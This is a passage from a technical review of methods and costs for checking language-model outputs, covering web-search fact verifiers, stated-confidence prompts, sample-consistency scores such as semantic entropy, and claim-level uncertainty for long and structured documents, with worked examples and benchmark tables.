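Extraction's input can grow even faster than the number of claims. VeriScore makes one extraction call per sentence and, according to Rajendhran and colleagues, includes the full reply in each call. Doubling the length of the reply doubles both the number of calls and the input to each, so extraction uses about four times as many input tokens.

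### What a current agent costs

The prices in that example come from *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compared the cost of writing an article with the cost of checking it. Seven language models wrote short news-style articles. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then extracted 10 to 20 claims from each article and checked them on the web, along with the people, institutions and contact details the article named. The table gives average costs per article in US cents.

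| Model that wrote the article | Checking ÷ writing | Writing | Checking: total | Of which web search | Of which tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6 | 4.34 | 15.48 | 9.44 | 6.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 11.50 | 6.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.6 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 10.51 | 6.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.0 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 10.61 | 6.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7 | 1.07 | 16.76 | 10.71 | 6.05 |
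| Qwen3.5 Flash | 147.2 | 0.14 | 20.67 | 13.79 | 6.87 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 169.0 | 0.13 | 21.60 | 14.36 | 7.24 |
| Overall | 12.4 | 1.45 | 17.86 | 11.46 | 6.40 |

Checking an article cost 12.4 times as much as writing it, but this ratio depends mostly on which model wrote the article. The most expensive writing model cost 33 times as much as the cheapest, while the cost of checking only varied between 15 and 22 cents. Switching to a cheaper writing model therefore raises the ratio steeply, even if the cost of checking hardly changes.

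Web search accounts for almost two-thirds of the checking cost. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for checking whether the people a search service returns meet the user's criteria, where web search accounted for 75 of the 86 cents spent on each query.

*VEX-Bench* estimates its checking costs. It counts searches and multiplies them by one provider's price, and it estimates the number of tokens from the length of the agent's transcripts. If searches cost a tenth as much, the total would fall from about 18 cents to under 8 cents, and the tokens would then cost more than the searches.

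At 2.5 cents per search, 11.46 cents pays for only 4.6 searches. The agent had at least ten claims to check, so it must have used one search for several claims or judged some without searching.

The articles were also deliberate misinformation, which limits the comparison with ordinary outputs. An invented claim may take longer to check than an honest mistake, because the agent can keep looking for evidence that doesn't exist. A crude falsehood may take less time than a true but obscure claim. The 18 cents is therefore a rough guide to the cost of checking a few hundred words against the web. A hospital checking a discharge summary would search the patient's notes instead, and would pay mainly for the tokens needed to read them.

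### Why long documents cost more

Wang and colleagues counted claims, calls and tokens for five verifiers on 380 replies that averaged 465 words. The last column of the table is a cost estimate based on the *VEX-Bench* prices. ElementCheck's "claims" are whole sentences, and FaStFact's "searches" are calls to a service that retrieves web pages. There are no token counts for VeriFastScore.

| Verifier | Claims | Model calls | Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written | Estimated cost |
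|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 125.0 | 94.0 | 35,907 | 23,000 | $2.80 |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 45.3 | 33.6 | 26,845 | 3,916 | $0.98 |
| VeriFastScore | 28.3 | 57.1 | 19.6 | – | – | – |
| ElementCheck | 17.5 | 26.0 | 21.3 | 21,627 | 3,761 | $0.65 |
| FaStFact | 17.3 | 22.7 | 4.7 | 21,337 | 1,489 | $0.20 |

SAFE splits the same replies into almost three times as many claims as VeriScore does, and its estimated cost is almost three times as high. The extra claims bring no visible benefit. Wang and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing gives 50%. With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE averaged 53.5% over three benchmarks, VeriScore 64.5% and ElementCheck 64.8%. Wang and colleagues tested SAFE with only that model because it was so expensive to run.

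A low cost per document can mean that the verifier skipped much of the document. FaStFact is the cheapest verifier in the table, but it leaves more unchecked. With GPT-4o-mini, it gave a verdict on only 33% and 18% of the sentences that needed one in two collections of scientific answers.

Harder claims cost more to check because each one requires more reading. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied reports that research agents had written on specialist questions. The best of four verifiers that rely on snippets classified only 58.5% of the claims correctly, and VeriScore classified 52.5% correctly. About three-fifths of the claims were supported, so a verifier that accepted every claim would have done about as well as the best of them.

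The DeepFact-Eval agent reads the whole report for context, then searches for relevant papers and summarises them. It asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if the evidence is too thin. With GPT-4.1 it reached 83.4% accuracy without any training. It read 517,000 tokens per claim at a cost of $1.16, so a report with 200 claims would cost $232 to check.

Even at that price, DeepFact-Eval accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported claims, judging by its published precision and recall.

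Human experts working alone were not a reliable alternative. Specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in their own fields, including 143 whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Alone, the specialists got 60.8% of those right. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143, so the specialists must have missed at least 33 planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing an agent's verdicts and evidence, which made experts with this help the best verifiers in this setting.

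### Why related claims cause repeated searches

The Einstein paragraph also shows where a verifier wastes money. Searches for his birthplace and his year of birth will return the same biographies, and searches for the year of his Nobel Prize and the reason for it will both return pages about the prize. A verifier that handles each claim separately pays for all four searches and reads much of the same material twice. Reusing stored results from old queries doesn't help much, because each query is worded differently.

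Zheng and colleagues found that between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links that claim-by-claim verifiers retrieved for a reply were repeats. Across their two test sets, earlier systems made from 16 searches per reply (VeriFastScore) to 107 (SAFE).

Their own verifier, EAVer, made about three. It works in these steps:

1. List the claims, and give each one a confidence level and the name of the person or thing it is about.
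2. Group the claims that share a name.
3. If every claim in a group has high confidence, judge the group without searching. Otherwise, run a search for the group.
4. Write a short note on what the search found, and keep it in view for later claims.
5. Give a verdict on every claim.

All five claims in the Einstein paragraph would fall into one group. If the model were unsure only about the prize, it would search for that and judge the other claims from memory.

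Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer, a small open model whose best version is built on Qwen3-8B, on 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8. On human-labelled replies, the full version made 4.1 searches per reply. When they removed its features one at a time, it made 5.7 without the notes, 6.4 without the grouping, and 7.7 when it had to search even for claims it was confident about. Skipping those searches carries some risk, because EAVer's verdicts on high-confidence claims were right only 85% of the time.

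A customer can lower the cost by checking related claims in groups, which requires no training but reduces accuracy. When DeepFact-Eval checked claims in groups of five, its cost per claim fell from $1.16 to $0.30 and its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 77.9%. With groups of ten, the cost was $0.21 and the accuracy was 76.3%. Checking the 200-claim report in groups of ten would cost $42 instead of $232, and the verifier would misjudge about 47 claims instead of 33.

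### What a single reading misses

A much cheaper option is to have the best available model read the document once and mark doubtful claims. Zheng and colleagues also tested this. They gave each model a question and a reply, and had it list and judge the claims in one call, without searching. The table compares two of these models with verifiers that search. The error columns show the share of unsupported claims that each one accepted.

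| Verifier | Searches per reply | False acceptance, VeriFastScore test set | False acceptance, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one reading | 0 | 74.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one reading | 0 | 68.8% | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55.5% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |

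The 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 probably understates how well a single reading works. The labels in the VeriFastScore test set come from VeriScore, an automated checker that marks a claim as unsupported whenever its snippets don't confirm it. Some of those claims must be true, and Opus may have accepted them based on facts learned in training. The 42.1% on FaStFact-Bench is a better estimate because that benchmark has human labels.

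That is still a high rate for a final check. If a reply contains two unsupported claims and the model independently accepts each with a probability of 42%, it would let at least one through 66% of the time. The reader would then have less reason to check the document again, because a strong model had approved it.

A model that checks facts from memory tends to accept whatever sounds plausible. In 2023, Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check facts from biographies it had written, without access to Wikipedia. It accepted 90% of them, while human checkers had found support for 58%. Newer models have learned more facts, but not last week's news or a patient's medication list. Without the patient's notes, even the strongest model can only assess whether a discharge summary sounds reasonable.

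Adding search doesn't necessarily make a check strong either. SAFE, using GPT-4.1, made more than 100 searches per reply and still accepted 65.6% of the unsupported claims in FaStFact-Bench, slightly more than GPT-4.1 did on its own. FActScore and VeriScore, using the same model, did better than GPT-4.1 alone but worse than Opus without search. EAVer did better than all of them with three searches and a much smaller model, but it had been trained when to search and how to weigh the results.

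A single reading without evidence therefore counts as a cheap check, even if the model is capable or expensive. A strong verifier should at least compare each claim with evidence from outside the model's memory. Users also need to know how often it accepts wrong claims in documents like theirs, because the systems in the table miss more than a third of wrong claims even though they search the web.

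## Asking for confidence and comparing repeated answers

The simplest black-box checks are to ask the generator how likely its answer is to be right, or to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Neither uses outside evidence, so neither can replace a strong verifier. Researchers have tested them mostly on questions with short answers, such as a name, a date or a diagnosis, because short answers are easy to compare.

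### Four ways to ask

The table shows four ways to get a *stated confidence*, which is the model's reported probability that its answer is right. The example question is "Which city was Australia's seat of government in 1920?" The answer is Melbourne, because Parliament didn't move to Canberra until 1927, but Canberra is an easy mistake to make. The replies in the table are invented.

| Method | What the prompt asks for | Possible reply |
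|---|---|---|
| Single number | Reasoning, then one answer and its probability | Melbourne 0.95 |
| Top K answers (here K = 2) | The K best guesses, each with a probability | Melbourne 0.80, Canberra 0.30 |
| Verbalized probability distribution (VPD) | Several answers and "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1 | Melbourne 0.65, Canberra 0.20, Sydney 0.05, none of the above 0.10 |
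| Words of doubt | An answer that expresses any doubt in words | "It was probably Melbourne" |

With top K and VPD, the candidate with the highest probability becomes the model's answer, and its probability becomes the score. When the model expresses doubt in words, a program looks up the phrase in a list, which might give "probably" a score of 0.7. The scores in the list can come from people's ratings of such phrases or from a small set of graded answers.

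A VPD prompt could read:

> Which city was Australia's seat of government in 1920? Think step by step. List up to four possible answers and add "None of the above". Give each entry a probability from 0 to 1, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Finish with the list in JSON.

JSON is a text format that programs can read easily. For mathematics problems, the prompts in *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) also require each candidate to be a number or short expression, which makes the candidates easier to compare.

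Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, proposed VPD because a model that rates only one answer may never consider the alternatives. Top K includes alternatives, but its probabilities can add up to more than 1, as they do in the table. Wang, Ma and Liu tested GPT-4.1 on two sets of open questions: HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, and a set of clinical cases that ask for a diagnosis. The AUROC was 67.9% for a single number, 70.5% for the top two answers and 71.8% for VPD.

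VPD improved calibration more. The calibration gap is the average difference between score and accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores. For GPT-4.1, it was 28 percentage points with a single number, 19 with the top two answers and 10 with VPD.

Including "None of the above" as an option improved the results, especially for the weaker model. Without it, the AUROC on the open questions fell from 71.8% to 68.8% for GPT-4.1 and from 68.1% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A model that can't list every plausible answer can assign the remaining probability to this option. When the prompt no longer required the probabilities to add up to 1, GPT-4.1's calibration gap grew from 10 to about 18 points. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards with a program reduced the gap to about 13 points, but the AUROC fell to 67.4%, so it was better to have the model make them add up to 1 itself.

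Better calibration doesn't always help a user decide what to recheck. On the clinical cases, VPD cut GPT-4.1's calibration gap from 26 points to 3, but AUROC rose only from 62.9% to 66.3%. A physician would learn fairly accurately how often GPT-4.1 gets such diagnoses right, but little about which ones it got wrong.

VPD did worse than asking for a single confidence number when Qwen3-4B answered olympiad mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, and AUROC fell from 74% to 65%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step calculation leaves little room for plausible alternatives. A single number is the safer choice for calculations. VPD also helped less with GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. Its AUROC over five datasets averaged 77.8% with VPD and 76.0% with a single number.

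### Numbers that are too high and too similar

The confidence scores that models state are often far too high. In the benchmark by Wang and Zhang, Qwen3-4B answered 26% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its single stated confidence scores had a calibration gap of 64 points. A customer can correct this with a sample of graded answers, for example by treating a stated 0.95 as 0.4 if 40% of the graded answers with that score were right.

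A model that gives most of its answers the same confidence is harder to deal with. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values, and it gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%. Any threshold accepts either all of those answers or none of them. If accepting them lets too many errors through, the next stricter threshold rejects more than half of all the outputs.

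*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) reports similar bunching in grey-box self-evaluation, when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to trivia questions. So many answers scored close to 1 that any threshold low enough to accept a useful share of the correct answers also accepted at least 24% of the wrong ones.

### Comparing repeated answers

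*Sample consistency*, the degree to which several answers to the same question agree in meaning, doesn't depend on the model's opinion of itself. A typical check works like this:

1. Get the answer that needs checking. Here it is "Melbourne".
2. Ask the same question several more times, with the temperature setting high enough for the answers to vary.
3. Compare the answers in pairs with an entailment model. Run each pair in both directions, because "Melbourne" implies "a city in Victoria" but not the reverse.
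4. Turn the agreements and contradictions into a score.

Suppose the five extra answers are "Melbourne", "It was Melbourne", "Melbourne, Victoria", "Canberra" and "Sydney". The first three mean the same thing, so the answers form clusters of 3, 1 and 1.

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares the answer being checked with each extra answer and averages the probabilities that they contradict each other. In the version that Wang and Zhang use, the entailment model has only two labels, "implies" and "contradicts". Its contradiction probabilities might be 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for the three Melbourne answers and 0.97 for each of the other two. The average is 0.40, which gives a confidence of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. For a longer text, SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence separately in this way.

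*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The count-based form needs no token probabilities:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in cluster k. For clusters of 3, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

With five answers, H is 0 if they all agree and ln 5, or 1.61, if they all differ.

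The *graph-degree score* treats the answers as points in a network. The link between two answers has a strength from 0 to 1, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. An answer's degree is the sum of its links, including a link of 1 to itself. For M answers,

U = 1 − (sum of all degrees) / M²

If the entailment model assigns every pair a probability of 0 or 1, each Melbourne answer in the example has a degree of 3 and each of the other two has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11, so U = 1 − 11/25 = 0.56.

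With such clear-cut clusters, five answers can produce only seven patterns, and both scores put them in the same order:

| Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy | Graph-degree score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 0.80 |

Semantic entropy from five answers can therefore take only seven values, so its scores bunch together too. The graph-degree score can take values in between because it counts partial agreement. Suppose one of the Melbourne answers had been "a city in Victoria". The other two Melbourne answers imply it, but it doesn't imply them, so it goes in a separate cluster and semantic entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.33. The graph-degree score rises only from 0.56 to 0.64, because it gives the link between this answer and each of the other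 two a strength of about 0.5.

Semantic entropy and the graph-degree score measure how much the extra answers differ from each other, regardless of which answer the user received. If the answer being tested had been "Canberra", both scores would be the same, but SelfCheckGPT's score would rise from 0.40 to about 0.78 because four of the five extra answers contradict "Canberra".

A program can also compare answers by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning. In Wang and Zhang's tests, comparing embeddings worked slightly worse than checking entailment. Two answers that differ only in a date can have very similar embeddings even though they contradict each other.

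### One good prompt or five answers

Wang and Zhang compared 24 black-box methods on GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. They used open questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, and multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The questions in CoQA form a conversation about a passage. They tested each method on 500 questions per dataset and used another 50 to adjust settings. GPT-5.1 marked the open answers against reference answers.

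The table gives AUROC in percent on the open questions. The number of calls includes the one that produces the answer.

| Method | Calls | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of doubt | 1 | 71.6 | 68.8 | 67.4 | 71.6 | 69.84 |
| Single number | 1 | 72.8 | 66.5 | 72.6 | 76.6 | 72.15 |
| Top two answers | 1 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 75.7 | 79.7 | 74.63 |
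| VPD | 1 | 76.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 77.14 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 71.7 | 76.09 |
| Graph-degree score | 6 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 78.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 6 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 75.0 | 78.28 |
| VPD over five samples | 5 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 80.9 | 82.53 |

A single VPD call did slightly better on average than semantic entropy and came within about a point of SelfCheckGPT, using a fraction of the compute. The results varied widely by model. On GPT-5-mini, one VPD call beat all three agreement scores by 7 to 10 points. On the Qwen3 models, the agreement scores did better, and the gap was widest for Qwen3-30B on TriviaQA, where VPD reached 70% and SelfCheckGPT 84%. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more, which could make answers with the same meaning look different.

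Running the VPD prompt five times combines both kinds of evidence. A program groups the answers by meaning, averages the stated probabilities in each group and picks the group with the highest average. This added 6 to 8 points on three of the models but nothing on GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini result is uncertain because the model answered 94% of the CoQA questions correctly, leaving only 28 wrong answers to detect, and a few of them could move the AUROC by several points. VPD's lead over semantic entropy on GPT-5-mini is more convincing because it appears on all three datasets.

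If scores follow bell curves, as assumed earlier, and a checker lets through 10% of wrong answers, the average AUROCs in the table imply that it would accept about 33% of the correct answers using a single number, 41% using one VPD call, and 52% using five. Even with five calls, nearly half of the correct answers would need review.

Calibration followed a similar order, with an average gap of 23 points for a single number, 14 for one VPD call and 9 for five. But repeating the question can make calibration worse when the model is nearly always right. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini's gap was 1 point for a single stated number and 19 for five VPD calls. If 94% of the answers are correct, most scores should be close to 1, but each stray disagreement pulls a score down. Agreement scores aren't probabilities, so a customer who wants probabilities needs graded answers to convert them.

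Methods that use the listed options tend to do better on multiple-choice questions. T3, the best method on TruthfulQA, has the generator write an argument for each option, then shows the generator all the arguments and asks for its top answers with probabilities. T3 averaged 85.8%, compared with about 80% for one call with either top two or VPD, and 69% for semantic entropy.

These are public question sets, and all four models are older than the GPT-6 models that OpenAI sells. Text-only checks did worse in *OpenHalDet*, whose tasks also include summaries and tool calls. A customer using a current closed model could reasonably try one VPD call first, then test on graded answers whether four more calls improve the results enough to justify the cost.

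### Combining confidence and agreement

Stated confidence and sample consistency can disagree because judging an answer is a different task from producing one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-8B. The answer the model was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest for only 592 questions. Each signal may therefore catch errors that the other misses, and several methods try to use both.

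Combining a model's rating of its own answer with the agreement between repeated answers doesn't guarantee an improvement. BSDetector adds 0.7 times the agreement score to 0.3 times the model's rating. The rating is 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". If the agreement score for Melbourne is 0.60 and the model rates the answer "correct", the combined score is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72. In Wang and Zhang's tests, BSDetector averaged 77.6%, slightly less than SelfCheckGPT on its own.

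Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, test whether stated confidence survives pressure. They ask each question five times, with instructions that range from "very cautious" to "very confident". The very cautious prompt tells the model to give most answers a low score. The final score is

c = μ × κ_ans × κ_conf

where μ is the average stated confidence, κ_ans is the share of replies that give the most common answer, and κ_conf = 1 / (1 + σ/μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the five stated numbers. Suppose the numbers are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five replies say Melbourne. Then μ is 0.8, σ is 0.14 and κ_conf is 0.85, so the score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.54.

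SteerConf had the highest average AUROC on Wang and Zhang's open questions, 82.6%, just ahead of VPD with five samples. On GPT-5-mini, its AUROC was 79.5%, lower than VPD's with a single call. It was also poorly calibrated on that model. With SteerConf, GPT-5-mini answered 96% of the CoQA questions correctly, but its confidence scores were off by 44 points, probably because it was too strict in following the instruction to be cautious.

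Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DiNCo, checks how much confidence a model assigns to answers that contradict each other. In their example, a model with little information about a person called Kang Ji-hwan may be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. Both can't be true, so the 60% probably reflects a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt suggests. In their tests, models' total confidence in competing answers was higher, on average, when the model's own answer was wrong.

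DiNCo corrects for this in four steps:

1. Have the model suggest alternatives to its answer.
2. Ask in separate calls how confident it is in the answer and in each alternative.
3. Divide the confidence in the answer by the total, unless the total is below 1. An entailment model gives less weight to alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer.
4. Average the result with the share of repeated answers that agree.

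If the model gives 0.9 to Melbourne, 0.8 to Canberra and 0.3 to Sydney, the total is 2.0 and Melbourne's corrected confidence is 0.9 / 2.0, or 0.45. If 60% of the repeated answers are Melbourne, the final score is (0.45 + 0.60) / 2, or about 0.53.

With access to token probabilities, DiNCo used ten calls and was better calibrated than comparing 100 repeated answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the black-box version on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the calibration gap from 22 points for plain agreement to 16, but it ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 60.5% compared with 75.0% for agreement. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AUROCs were 69.7% for DiNCo and 74.8% for agreement. Grading a sample can correct poor calibration but not a poor ranking, so on this evidence a customer without token probabilities would do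 better to use the ten calls for plain agreement.

Wang and Zhang report a much better average for DiNCo, 81.7%, but they asked for five candidates and their scores in a single prompt, whereas Wang and Stengel-Eskin insist on separate calls. A model that sees all the candidates together can use simple arithmetic to make the scores consistent, which hides the contradictions that DiNCo is supposed to find. The 81.7% is therefore better evidence for combining a top-K prompt with repeated answers than for DiNCo itself.

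Customers who would rather choose a mixture for their own task can use *UQLM*, the software toolkit from CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health insurance company. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe its scores, which all run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more confidence. For the original Melbourne answer and the five extra ones:

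- The exact match rate is 0.20, because only one extra answer uses exactly the same text.
- The non-contradiction score is about 0.60, because three of the five extra answers are compatible with the original.
- The normalised semantic entropy score is 1 − H / ln 6. It counts the original answer too, so the clusters are 4, 1 and 1, H is 0.87 and the score is 0.52.

The exact match rate suits numbers and multiple-choice letters, but it penalises harmless differences in wording. *UQLM* can combine these scores with others in a weighted average, using weights tuned on answers the customer has graded. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the best individual score varied by dataset, and that the tuned average usually beat its components. Tuning the weights needs more graded answers than setting a threshold, because it fits several numbers instead of one. With only ten wrong answers in the sample, weights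 for five scores could easily fit chance patterns.

### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement scores work only if the model's answers vary when it is wrong. Suppose it wrongly answers "Canberra" every time, because it has learned that Canberra is the capital but not when it became the capital. Semantic entropy and the graph-degree score are then both 0, and SelfCheckGPT finds no contradiction. The model's stated confidence is also likely to be high, because it is based on the same mistake. DiNCo might detect the problem, but only if the model also accepted Melbourne when asked about it separately.

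Drawing more samples helps reveal an error when the model repeats it less consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all five of five samples will repeat it 59% of the time, but all 20 of 20 samples will do so only 12% of the time. If the model gives that answer 99% of the time, all 20 samples will still repeat it 82% of the time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these repeated mistakes self-consistent errors. It found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or more. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on self-consistent errors.

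A better model can make an agreement check less useful. For example, suppose a small model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and a larger one makes 50, with 30 self-consistent errors in each case. A check that accepts only unanimous answers will accept at least 30 wrong answers from each model, which is 30% of the small model's errors but 60% of the larger one's.

Wang and Zhang's results on TriviaQA fit this pattern. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 81% and 82% on the two Qwen3 models, but only 73% on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 71% on GPT-5-mini, two models that answered far more of the questions correctly. The decline did not appear on HotpotQA, where DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest AUROC of the four, so the effect may depend on the kind of question.

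Asking the same model again can't expose an error it always makes. But *Too Consistent to Detect* also found that self-consistent errors often differ between models, so a second model might well answer "Melbourne".

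## Extending the comparison to long text and to a second model

Short answers either match or they don't, but long texts nearly always match in some places and differ in others. Here are two invented drafts of the same discharge summary:

| Item | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for admission | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Treatment | Amoxicillin for five days | Amoxicillin for five days |
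| Apixaban dose at discharge | 5 mg twice a day | 2.5 mg twice a day |
| Kidney function test | Due in one week | Not mentioned |
| Living situation | Not mentioned | Lives alone |

Apixaban is a blood thinner, so the difference in dose matters most. An entailment model that compares the drafts as wholes would classify neither as implying the other, even if the doses matched, because each draft leaves out something that the other includes. Five drafts like these would form five clusters, so semantic entropy would be at its maximum whether or not a dose was wrong. Comparing embeddings could instead score the drafts as almost identical despite the different doses.

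Whole-text comparison can also find too much agreement. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), semantic entropy was zero for 99% of the hallucinated outputs in a set of financial summaries, because all the samples for each output fell into a single cluster. Some of those samples may have repeated the same error, and the comparison may have missed differences between others.

### Testing one draft's claims against the others

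A better approach is to split one draft into parts and look for each part in the other drafts. *LUQ* (2024) introduced an early version, which measures how well the other drafts support each sentence and averages the results into one uncertainty score for the response. On six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, this score tracked the accuracy of long answers better than earlier methods did. An extension, LUQ-Ensemble, collects responses from several models and keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty.

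An average can rank whole responses, but it doesn't show that the dose is wrong. Later methods therefore split drafts into claims and score each one separately. The simplest score is *support*, S, the share of drafts that state or imply the claim. If four of five drafts give the dose as 5 mg and the fifth gives 2.5 mg, the 5 mg claim has a support of 0.8 and the 2.5 mg claim has 0.2.

A claim gets the same support score whether the other drafts contradict it or don't mention it. If only Draft B mentions that the patient lives alone, that claim also scores 0.2, even if it is true. SelfCheckGPT counts contradictions, so it would not penalise this claim. Neither score shows what a draft leaves out. To find omissions, a checker has to list the claims that most other drafts make and see whether this draft includes them.

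Support also fails when several drafts make up the same thing. In an example from *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B wrote five short biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Three of them described him as an Irish architect. One of those three added a firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were false. The claim that Byrne is an Irish architect still had a support of 0.60.

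Once a model has written "architect", the rest of the text has to fit. Fan and colleagues' method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (a different method, Introspective UQ, shares its initials), therefore questions the model about each claim separately:

1. Sample five drafts, split them into claims and calculate the support for each claim.
2. Have the model write up to three questions that each claim answers, such as "What is Rory Byrne's profession?"
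3. Have the model answer each question three times without seeing the draft.
4. Have the model estimate how far each answer contradicts the claim and the claims before it in the draft. The claim's *faithfulness*, F, is 1 minus the average contradiction.
5. Trust the claim less if its own faithfulness is low, or if the claims just before it had low faithfulness.

For Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated the contradictions at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so F = 1 − 2.5/3 = 0.17, and the claim lost most of the credit it had gained from support. The 0.5 is odd, because "architect" doesn't contradict "Irish architect". A rating of 0 would have given an F of 0.33. The model grades its own answers here, and its grading adds errors.

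One of the invented awards had a faithfulness of 0.72, because naming a different award doesn't contradict the first. Its support was only 0.20, since no other draft mentioned it. Each signal was low for a false claim that scored fairly high on the other.

To carry doubt forward through a draft, Fan and colleagues give claim i the weight

W(i) = Σ (1 − F(j)) × e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over claims j = 1 to i

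where λ sets how quickly the effect of an earlier claim fades. Their formula for the final uncertainty is U = S × W. Taken literally, this would make a claim more uncertain the more drafts supported it. The Byrne example describes the opposite, with low faithfulness reducing the credit for support, so anyone implementing the method should follow the example.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 people from FActScore's biographies and 50 topics from LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers. GPT-4o labelled each claim by comparing it with Wikipedia. The table gives AUROC in percent. Closeness centrality is an older method that links each claim to the drafts that support it and scores the claim by its position in the resulting network.

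| Method | Biographies, GPT-4o | Biographies, average of six models | LongFact, GPT-4o | LongFact, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | 73.2 | 83.3 | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| Closeness centrality | 74.9 | 84.1 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Interrogative UQ | 74.8 | 86.4 | 73.3 | 74.0 |

The questions help only a little, and least on GPT-4o's biographies, where the older method does just as well. GPT-4o was the most faithful of the models that Fan and colleagues compared, so there may have been fewer errors to detect. Current models could make even fewer, although nobody appears to have tested the method on them.

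Fan and colleagues report using 47.3% more tokens than the older method, but their baseline includes almost 100,000 tokens per topic for labelling claims against Wikipedia, which a customer wouldn't do. Without those tokens, the questions, answers and contradiction ratings add about 81%, bringing the total to roughly 254,000 tokens to score all the claims in five drafts of around 260 tokens each.

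### Scoring each field of a structured document

Many business documents don't need splitting, because the customer asks the model to fill in named fields such as vendor, date and amount. The customer then needs to know which field to recheck. Goh and Mueller (2026) describe a method for this, CONSTRUCT, in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*. Both work at Cleanlab, which has published the code and whose finance and insurance customers use the method.

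In their example, an invoice dated February 12, 2024 asks for $1,530.00. The model extracts the vendor and currency correctly but gives the date as February 31 and the amount as 1530.50. CONSTRUCT scores the four fields as follows:

| Field | Extracted value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Brightstone Manufacturing | 0.99 |
| Date | 2024-02-31 | 0.03 |
| Amount | 1530.50 | 0.16 |
| Currency | USD | 0.98 |

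When a second model, the verifier, sees the document and scores all the extracted fields in one call, it finds fewer errors than when it scores each field in a separate call. Goh and Mueller attribute this to the verifier having to divide a limited capacity among many fields, with no indication of which need the most attention. This is a plausible guess, since they compared only the results. If the verifier gives only one overall score, it can skip some fields entirely.

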